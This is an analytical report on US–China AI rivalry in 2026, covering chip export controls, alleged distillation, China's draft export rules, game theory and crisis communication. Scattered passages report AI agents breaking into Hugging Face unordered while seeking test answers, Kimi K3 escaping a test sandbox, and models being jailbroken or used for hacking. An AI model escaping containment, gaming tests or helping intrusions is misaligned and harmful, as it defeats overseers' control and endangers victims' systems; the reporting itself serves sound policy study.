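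For much of 2026, Beijing arguably did more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of China. The US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies held back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use Chinese chips. Chinese officials also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips have to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its share of the revenue. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance must stay outside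 the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Smugglers supply chips without either government's permission. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on December 3 that computers containing the company's chips were reaching China illegally. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken export rules, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

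The main known inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, after failing to inspect some shipments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Nvidia is badly placed to find any because it could not inspect every shipment. The Justice Department is also investigating.

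The inquiry became a political scandal in November, after reports of Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of passing information to Chinese intelligence. Huang does not believe the executive did so, and prosecutors have brought no public charges. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants to know why the government let Nvidia put security at risk, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on December 17. Nvidia promises to deploy tracking software against smuggling, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, and two bipartisan bills would add controls on chip exports. There is no reliable count of smuggled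 chips, so nobody can say how much difference these measures would make.

### Renting computing power abroad

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that American rules restricted shipping advanced chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent capacity elsewhere. A company in Beijing could, for example, use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

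Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share their computing through a network count as one. The US Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

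The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre's operator won't disclose them, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. The limit also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains a model for a Chinese company. Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because Commerce considers smuggling from there more likely. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

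The limit makes it hard to train a large model but not to run one. If each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 chips would need roughly two years to do the 2×10^25 operations used to train the largest Chinese models. But an attacker with a finished model only has to run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, so it would fit in the memory of 16 H200s. A data centre could give Chinese customers more than 40 sets of 16 chips without a licence, and hackers could rent more at an unconnected site.

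The limit also seems inconsistent with American chip sales. Ten companies with allowances of 75,000 could buy 750,000 H200s, a thousand times as many as one foreign data centre can offer Chinese customers without a licence. One defence of the limit is that rented chips may be newer than the H200.

The rule may not survive a court challenge because, like the June order against Anthropic, it conflicts with Commerce's earlier view that remote use is not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had supported the Remote Access Security Act. The government has a stronger legal position when it attaches conditions to a new shipment of chips than when it restricts how a Malaysian data centre uses chips the centre already owns. Commerce's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed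 its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Moonshot also allegedly acquired servers with GB300s, Nvidia chips that China is not allowed to buy, and used more of them in Thailand.

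Distillation is common, and Kratsios accepted that developers legitimately use it to make smaller, cheaper models. He objected to distilling someone else's model secretly and on a large scale. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions on companies that stole American technology, according to Hamit (2026) in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

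Kratsios cited government information without publishing it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes two clues available to outsiders. A widely shared screenshot showed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers.

Moonshot did not respond publicly at first, but an employee, Randy Xia, did. Xia wrote sarcastically that since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by building a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Beijing has rejected similar accusations before and attributes China's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation. Several researchers also complained that the US claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations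 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Xia's timeline leaves out June 9 to 12, when Fable 5 was available before the export order shut it off. Even five weeks would be too short to build K3 from scratch, but could be enough to improve a nearly finished model with Fable's answers. K3's mistakes about its name suggest that its training data included text from some version of Claude. That text could have come from the older models that Moonshot allegedly questioned, or from answers people had posted online. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, but the public evidence doesn't show that Fable's were among them or that they made much difference.

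Developers will struggle to stop distillation on their own. Anthropic estimates that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies created more than 24,000 fake accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which could look like a busy programmer's normal use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began sharing information about such attempts in April, which should help when the same people open accounts with all three.

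Fable's safeguards should keep most answers that directly teach hacking out of the material a rival can copy. But Anthropic says Moonshot's questions covered programming, reasoning and the use of tools and computers, and a model that is good at those will probably be better at hacking too.

### The months that a restriction buys

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on July 27. Once a model's weights are public, a government can punish the developer or ban companies from using the model, but it can't recall the copies or make the people who hold them keep the safeguards. K3 would therefore stay in circulation even if Washington completely won the distillation dispute.

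In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had put the gap at six to ten months. The newer estimate is the best available guide to how long a restriction can work. If it held for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between early August and early November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an equivalent would be due between mid-March and mid-June 2027, if the estimate holds for the latest jumps in ability.

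Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar. A well-run bank can install its critical patches in that time, but many organisations can't, because they take months to install a patch once the software maker has written it. The delay could be somewhat longer than half a year, because rivals can't easily distil a model they can't use.

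Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief at AiEnsured, told NDTV that the gap is "collapsing exponentially" and will soon disappear. Two overlapping ranges are weak evidence for that. A lag of a few months can also matter more when models improve as fast as OpenAI's did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### China's own export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. It was still a draft in mid-November, but companies already had to register planned exports of the technologies on it.

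For large models, the licence requirement would cover the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model would count as large if it met any of three tests: at least 10^26 training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on a measure such as performance or usage. As of October 20, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold and only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The top-ten test is much vaguer, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and rankings differ.

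The exemptions are broad. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing the model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own data centre abroad could get an automatic licence.

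The hacking provisions are stricter. China would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would license exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The commerce ministry said the aim was to keep AI safe and under human control, and to keep such tools from non-state groups that might attack infrastructure, defence or government systems. It denied targeting any country. The provisions cover only exports, so they would not stop hackers inside China from using the same tools. Together with China's existing rules on reporting flaws, they would also help keep the tools, and knowledge of the flaws they find, inside China.

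China also has commercial and strategic reasons. The draft would also require a licence for deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, according to ChinaTalk. Beijing reversed that purchase after a security review. A commentary on the Hong Kong site HK01 welcomed the controls as bargaining power against America's chip restrictions, since China can now restrict technologies in which it leads. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors called the draft "more than routine maintenance". The ministry's safety concerns may still be sincere, since American officials share its stated fear of criminals with powerful hacking tools.

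The draft would require developers to go through a licensing system before publishing a very capable model. Beijing plans to approve open-weight releases automatically, so the draft would not end the problem they pose, but officials could later use the system to demand safety tests. At present nobody outside the developer has a comparable chance to stop a release.

### Fewer attackers or less trust

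John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule as a way to keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Applied to cyberattacks, the argument is that a rival with less computing power will have weaker models and fewer agents to attack with, which gives defenders time to repair their systems.

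Some evidence suggests that a shortage of chips matters. The largest Chinese models have used about a fifth of the computing in Beijing's 10^26 threshold. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users days after K3 came out because it lacked capacity, and TeamT5 thinks the model's cost deters hackers. But a government short of chips will probably restrict ordinary customers' use before that of its spies. The shortage is therefore more likely to delay the next Chinese model, or to price out criminals, than to stop state hackers from using a model that already exists.

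The delay from chip controls is hard to measure. Chinese models narrowed the gap while the controls were in force, but they might have done so sooner with unlimited chips.

Critics of the controls argue that they destroy trust. For example, some Chinese officials suspected that even a permitted sale of the H200 might be a trap. China also threatened countermeasures against the November curbs, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero described a "spiral of additional export controls" that Beijing needs to stop, according to NDTV. The controls have made relations worse but have not so far prevented talks. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after the rule came out, and the Chinese account says both sides promised greater cooperation on AI.

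These restrictions may also encourage China to build parallel systems that American companies can't monitor. An American developer can't ban a group that runs a Chinese model on Chinese chips the way Anthropic banned GTG-1002. This is a real drawback of pushing Chinese users away from American models, but it is a weaker objection to the chip controls, because the hackers who chose DeepSeek for its price and weak safeguards would probably have chosen it without the controls. Beijing was also promoting Chinese chips when Washington was willing to allow H200 sales to China.

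Huang has argued that the world's AI systems should run on American technology. Selling chips to China would bring Nvidia revenue and might slow its Chinese competitors, but it would give Washington almost no influence over safeguards, because an H200 runs a model equally well whether or not the model refuses to hack. To change how Chinese developers test their models before publishing the weights, American officials would have to persuade the developers or their government. That will be harder if Beijing believes Washington talks about safety only to hold China back.

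## How security officials weigh incidents against competition

Chinese officials already say that Washington uses safety as a reason to hold other countries back. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that the states leading in AI might cite their own security to restrict what others can obtain, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). American officials are also suspicious of China's motives. Bessent said in May that he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were winning, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Officials in both countries have mostly used the same incidents to argue for policies they already favoured.

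### How governments describe the incidents

American officials talk mainly about theft and protection. Bessent told a House committee that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On September 8, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of data from American models, possibly "with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

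On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier (Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). The first claim fits most of the ARTEX attacks but is otherwise wrong. Hackers used Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign and in Mexico, and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. In September Anthropic described another group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). An official who believes that all attacks come from Chinese models has little reason to ask what American developers should change.

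Chinese officials and state media talk more about AI escaping control and about American carelessness. Beijing Review, a state magazine, treated the Hugging Face break-in as exposing a "fault line in AI security governance", according to 杨 (2026) in *Who's watching the machines?*. The Ministry of State Security published its own account of the German wiki case, complaining that the company had noticed the agents' behaviour within weeks but issued no specific public warning, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*. That criticism is fair, although a spy agency also benefits from making a rival's products look dangerous. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a test sandbox at AISI in August, according to NDTV's *Explained*.

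China's message has been inconsistent. When American executives warned about the same kind of danger in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused them of spreading fear and confrontation. He added that China had already placed AI under national laws, according to a Brazilian news report, *China* (2026). Beijing seems much more comfortable with the idea that American companies are careless than with the conclusion that everybody should slow down.

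Chinese officials also accuse the United States of preparing AI-powered attacks. In March 2026 news outlets reported that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about tools that would automatically search Chinese power grids and other sensitive networks for flaws. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that the United States had been "pre-positioning" (planting access for later use) in China's critical infrastructure since before AI, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). The following week Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, warned that unrestricted military use of AI risked "technological runaway", according to The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). In the September article, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade"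 in hacking. Martin points out that the article did not mention China's own hacking.

Allied officials mostly blame the AI companies. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach, and his government responded with new duties for developers. British and German officials worried about depending on models that Washington or a company could withhold. Allied officials share the American view of the threat from hackers. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. But no ally can rely on its own lead in AI for protection, so rules for developers appeal more to allies than to Washington.

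### The security dilemma

The Pentagon plan and the Chinese reply are a good example of a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking.

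Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states have both offensive and defensive reasons to break into each other's networks. A state that might want to disrupt a rival's systems in a crisis has to break in long beforehand, because finding a way in takes time. A state with no such plan still has a reason to break in, since the best warning of an attack often comes from inside the attacker's own networks. A victim that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell which motive is behind it, because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage. A cautious victim therefore assumes the worst and starts breaking into the other side's networks too.

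A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking called its reconnaissance plan "a response to what’s coming out of China". Mao in turn promised "all measures necessary" to protect Chinese networks. The plan was meant to find flaws that the United States could exploit in a conflict, so it was not purely defensive. Chinese agencies appear to prepare in much the same way. Leaked documents described by Martin appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Fortune (2025) reports that in October 2025 China accused the NSA of using 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre that keeps the country's standard time, but did not publish its evidence.

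Even a defensive project can make people in a rival state fear that they are falling behind. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

AI could ease or worsen the dilemma. If a model can get through a well-secured network in 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test, a government may feel less need to break into networks years before a crisis. But cheap agents would also let the government keep access to hundreds of foreign networks at once. And if an agent breaks in without orders, the victim could misread that intrusion too.

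Buchanan recommends stronger basic defences, partly because they threaten nobody. They are also the most obvious answer to AI-enabled hacking. An American bank that installs security patches becomes safer without giving Chinese officials any reason to worry.

### Staying ahead

Bessent said in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", and ranked it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Anthropic's *2028*, published in May, makes the case more fully. It argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state would have had first access and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. That seems right, since Chinese companies must already report software flaws to a ministry within two days.

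Anthropic also argues that a large lead makes it easier to be cautious, because in a close race companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. It wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It adds that China's developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and CAISI found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the CAISI figure comes from the government.

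ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter issue written in reply, mocks the idea of a brief window before AI transforms everything, because people in the field have been saying for years that such a moment is "two years away". It also disputes the assumption that armies and spy agencies will adopt each new ability almost immediately. The criticism of the predictions looks weaker after a year in which models went from failing AISI's hardest test to passing it every time. Its doubt about rapid adoption has held up better, since the Chinese state-affiliated hackers TeamT5 studied preferred cheap DeepSeek models to the more powerful Kimi K3.

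A bigger problem is that a lead protects a country from its rival's models but not from its own. American companies and a British institute ran the agents in all the break-ins that nobody ordered. The leading country's models are the most able to break out of a test, so a larger American lead could mean that more of these accidents start in the United States.

Anthropic would answer that the leader can give up some of its lead for safety. So far the White House has drawn the opposite conclusion. Asked in September about slowing down, President Trump said "we're leading China in AI" and "I want to keep it that way", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). AISI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are four to seven months behind. Neither Trump nor Bessent has said how large a lead would permit more caution, so their argument against slowing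 down applies equally to a lead of any size.

Chen makes a similar argument for China. In a translation by Cowhig (2026), the minister calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to keep the initiative in developing and governing it, but the two countries cannot both become safer by being ahead of the other.

### Cooperating on accidents while competing

Bessent also supports limited cooperation with China. In a speech on November 10, he said that talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and cover ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. A government can support such talks and still want to win the competition, because it gains nothing from mistaking a runaway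 agent for an attack.

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, offers a more self-interested reason for talking to China. She told an audience in San Francisco that talking shows Americans where Chinese AI is going, and asked whether Americans really wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

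The argument that talks about accidents are also a way to find weaknesses may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives China good reason to send people who know little and share little. This is probably the best objection to narrow cooperation, which works only if the two governments exchange real information that each side's spy agency would like to use. Short warnings that leave out the model's methods would reduce the problem.

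Another objection is that cooperating after accidents does little to prevent them. A warning channel, for example, would not have stopped OpenAI from giving agents impossible tasks. However, American companies can fix most of that problem with ordinary engineering, without China's consent. It therefore makes sense to use diplomacy for measures that need both governments, such as a warning channel.

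Bessent says in Seth's report that the Chinese are willing to talk "because we are ahead", but he may be wrong about their motive. Chinese regulators included AI acquiring resources and seeking power in a safety framework in September 2024, long before Mythos, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to NDTV. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told AFP in a story carried by Hürriyet Daily News that recent incidents had acted as "warning shots" in China. The United States was ahead throughout this period, however, so it is unclear from this record whether China would lose interest if it took the lead.

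### Slowing down together

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of agents will do for a shared goal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay gives no calculation for this. The December tests make a rapid rise in hacking ability easy to believe, but they had no human defenders, and taking over the internet is a far larger task than taking over one small network.

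Under the plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would spend more time making each model safe.

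OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. Trump said that "negative forces" were raising the alarm. House Speaker Mike Johnson predicted that hasty regulation would mean "we will lose the race to China". David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else’s permission". He also suspected that they wanted protection from lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but companies that fear such lawsuits presumably think such an attack is possible.

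China is the harder problem because its government has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. To Beijing, this looks like a request to stay second. Amodei accepts that checking compliance would be difficult. A government can count a rival's chips more easily than it can tell whether the rival's engineers have found a better way to use them.

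One critic, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, accused Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma in earlier writing and of making conflict more likely by emphasising hostility to China. The September essay partly addresses this criticism by proposing global coordination. But Anthropic still wants both to hold China back and to win its cooperation, and it has not explained what China would get in return.

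### A toy game

A joint statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A simple game shows when that pressure keeps them from slowing down. The numbers in it are invented, and their order matters much more than their exact values.

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to coordinate, by accepting common limits, or to race. If both coordinate, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 1 and the racer gets 4. If neither does, each gets 2. Racing also risks accidents, so both lose a further amount *L* unless both coordinate. The American result comes first in each cell:

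| | China coordinates | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States coordinates | 3, 3 | 1 − *L*, 4 − *L* |
| United States races | 4 − *L*, 1 − *L* | 2 − *L*, 2 − *L* |

If China coordinates, the United States gets 3 by coordinating and 4 − *L* by racing, so racing is better when *L* is below 1 and coordinating is better when *L* is above 1. The same is true for China, so when *L* is above 1, neither has a reason to break an agreement. But if China races, the United States gets 1 − *L* by coordinating and 2 − *L* by racing, so racing is better by 1 however large *L* is. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, even when both governments know it will end badly.

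When *L* is above 1, the choice depends on how far the United States trusts China to coordinate. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to that. Coordinating leaves the United States *L* − 1 better off if China also coordinates and 1 worse off if China does not. The expected gain is *p*(*L* − 1) − (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *pL* − 1, so coordinating makes sense only if *p* is greater than 1/*L*. For example, *p* must be above 50% if *L* is 2, but only above 25% if *L* is 4.

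Much of the September argument was about these numbers. Amodei thinks *L* is large and growing, while Trump says the predicted disasters "won't happen", which puts *L* near zero. Bessent's remarks concern the 1 for being left behind. If nothing else matters once China wins, that number should be far lower, and a state would need much more trust to risk being left behind.

The result changes if the loss falls mainly on one side. Suppose that accidents reduce China's payoff by 3 but the United States' by only 0.5. If China coordinates, the United States gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by coordinating, so it races. China then does better by racing as well, which leaves the United States with 1.5 and China with −1, although each would have got 3 if both had coordinated. China could still rescue the agreement by offering the United States something worth more than 0.5, such as farm purchases. China would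 be better off than if both raced as long as the offer was worth less than 4. But if it was worth more than 2, China would do better still by withholding it and racing while the United States held back. The agreement is therefore stable only if the offer is worth between 0.5 and 2.

The game leaves out losses to countries other than the United States and China. The Medicare breach harmed Australia, and neither power lost much. Such accidents could become quite serious without giving either power a reason to coordinate, unless Australia and others find a way to make the two powers bear the losses.

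The game also assumes that a country that slows down alone prevents no accidents, which is too pessimistic. An American company that contains its agents properly prevents its own break-ins whatever China does. If one country's caution halved the loss, each state would do better to coordinate once *L* exceeded 2, whatever the other did. Sacks has a point here, perhaps a stronger one than intended, because neither American companies nor the American government needed China's permission to guard against the accidents of 2026.

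### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would sabotage the project. It could hack the rival's training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since each side knows the other can do this, neither should dare to make an all-out attempt at dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

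Sabotage is the only approach in the toy game that removes mutual racing without relying on trust, and it requires no treaty. If a state that races can expect to lose more than 1 through sabotage, it does better to coordinate, whatever its rival does, even when *L* is zero.

But the threat of sabotage deters a government from racing only if it expects restraint to keep it from being sabotaged. Its rival would have to know how close it was to a dangerous model, and AI development doesn't produce a visible event like a nuclear test. OpenAI took weeks to find out what some of its own agents had been doing, so a foreign spy service could easily misjudge an entire laboratory's work. The sabotage would also have to delay the project for long enough to matter. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days in September and soon resumed training.

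Intrusions that nobody ordered make a policy of deterrence much more dangerous. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were looking for test answers. If they had instead broken into a Chinese developer's servers and damaged its training system, officials in Beijing who expected sabotage would have had good reason to think it had begun. A policy of deterrence would then call for retaliation against an attack that nobody had ordered. Such a policy would therefore need a reliable way to report accidents more than the alternatives would.

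### What the governments did

The White House dispute between security and speed delayed the June order on frontier models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that officials invited AI executives to the Oval Office in late May to watch Trump sign it, but abruptly cancelled after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks had reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted", and Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead. On May 29 Bessent was still describing the search for "the exact calculus between innovation and safety", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*.

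Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main change cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. In an analysis published on Mondaq, a law firm calls this a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

The argument that a longer review would have lost America its lead is weak. Developers could have kept training new models while officials examined a finished one, and Chinese companies can't easily distil a model before its release. A delay would mostly have hurt the developers' sales, which is a real harm but not the same as losing to China. Musk lobbied against the review in May and endorsed Amodei's concerns in September. The summer's incidents may have changed his mind, or he may have found a slowdown that bound every competitor more appealing than a government review.

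Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. The Express Tribune reported that the Pentagon had also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In both cases, officials wanted control over the technology enough to damage a developer that was keeping America ahead, so the government does not always put competition with other states first.

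Officials acted more forcefully on hostile hacking than on accidents. The June order followed Mythos Preview's demonstration of what an attacker could do, and the export order followed a jailbreak. After the accidental break-ins at Hugging Face, in Australia and elsewhere, the White House obtained a one-page accord under which companies police themselves. A policy of competing with other states deals more easily with a foreign attacker than with an American company that loses control of its own agents. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

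The Treasury and Commerce also approach the race differently. The order puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and gives it a leading part in designing the review, while Commerce is only consulted, through NIST. But Commerce decides who gets chips. In May, while Bessent was in Beijing insisting that America keep its lead, reports emerged that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals. He later told Congress that it was "very important" to keep advanced chips from other countries, yet in November he ruled out any change to the H200 policy.

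Each department can claim to be protecting the American lead, Commerce by earning money for American chipmakers and the Treasury by denying China computing power. The split is confusing for China, whose negotiators deal mainly with Bessent. He runs the economic relationship and much of AI policy, but he may not control the issue they most want to discuss.

Intelligence agencies also want to use these models for their own hacking. During the dispute over Claude, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to comply. The NSA was nevertheless using Mythos Preview that spring. Under the June order, the government was then to get an early look at every covered model whose developer took part. Lennett reported that Adam Thierer, who had criticised the review as licensing in disguise, also called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial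 complex".

Early access to AI models helps the NSA defend American networks, and there is no public evidence that it has used the review to prepare attacks. But the agency that judges how dangerous a model is may also be one of its keenest users. It has reason to resist a slowdown, and to withhold its findings from China even when sharing a test result would make both countries safer. China's Ministry of State Security is in the same position. It warns the public about runaway AI agents while, according to Western governments and researchers, Chinese state hackers keep breaking into foreign networks.

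China's conduct has been as mixed as America's. Its cyberspace regulator released an updated safety framework in September that treats loss of control over agents as a core risk, but Martin notes that it is guidance, not law. China also requires public-facing AI services to pass a government security review before launch, which is stricter than anything in the United States. Neither government has agreed to slow down, and both keep developing offensive tools. In practice, both have chosen to race while cooperating on accidents, so a lot depends on whether even that limited cooperation works.

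## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The warning channel is the most concrete step the two governments have agreed to on AI accidents, and reaching that agreement took almost three years. In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and approved talks on the dangers of AI. When officials met in Geneva the following May, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap".

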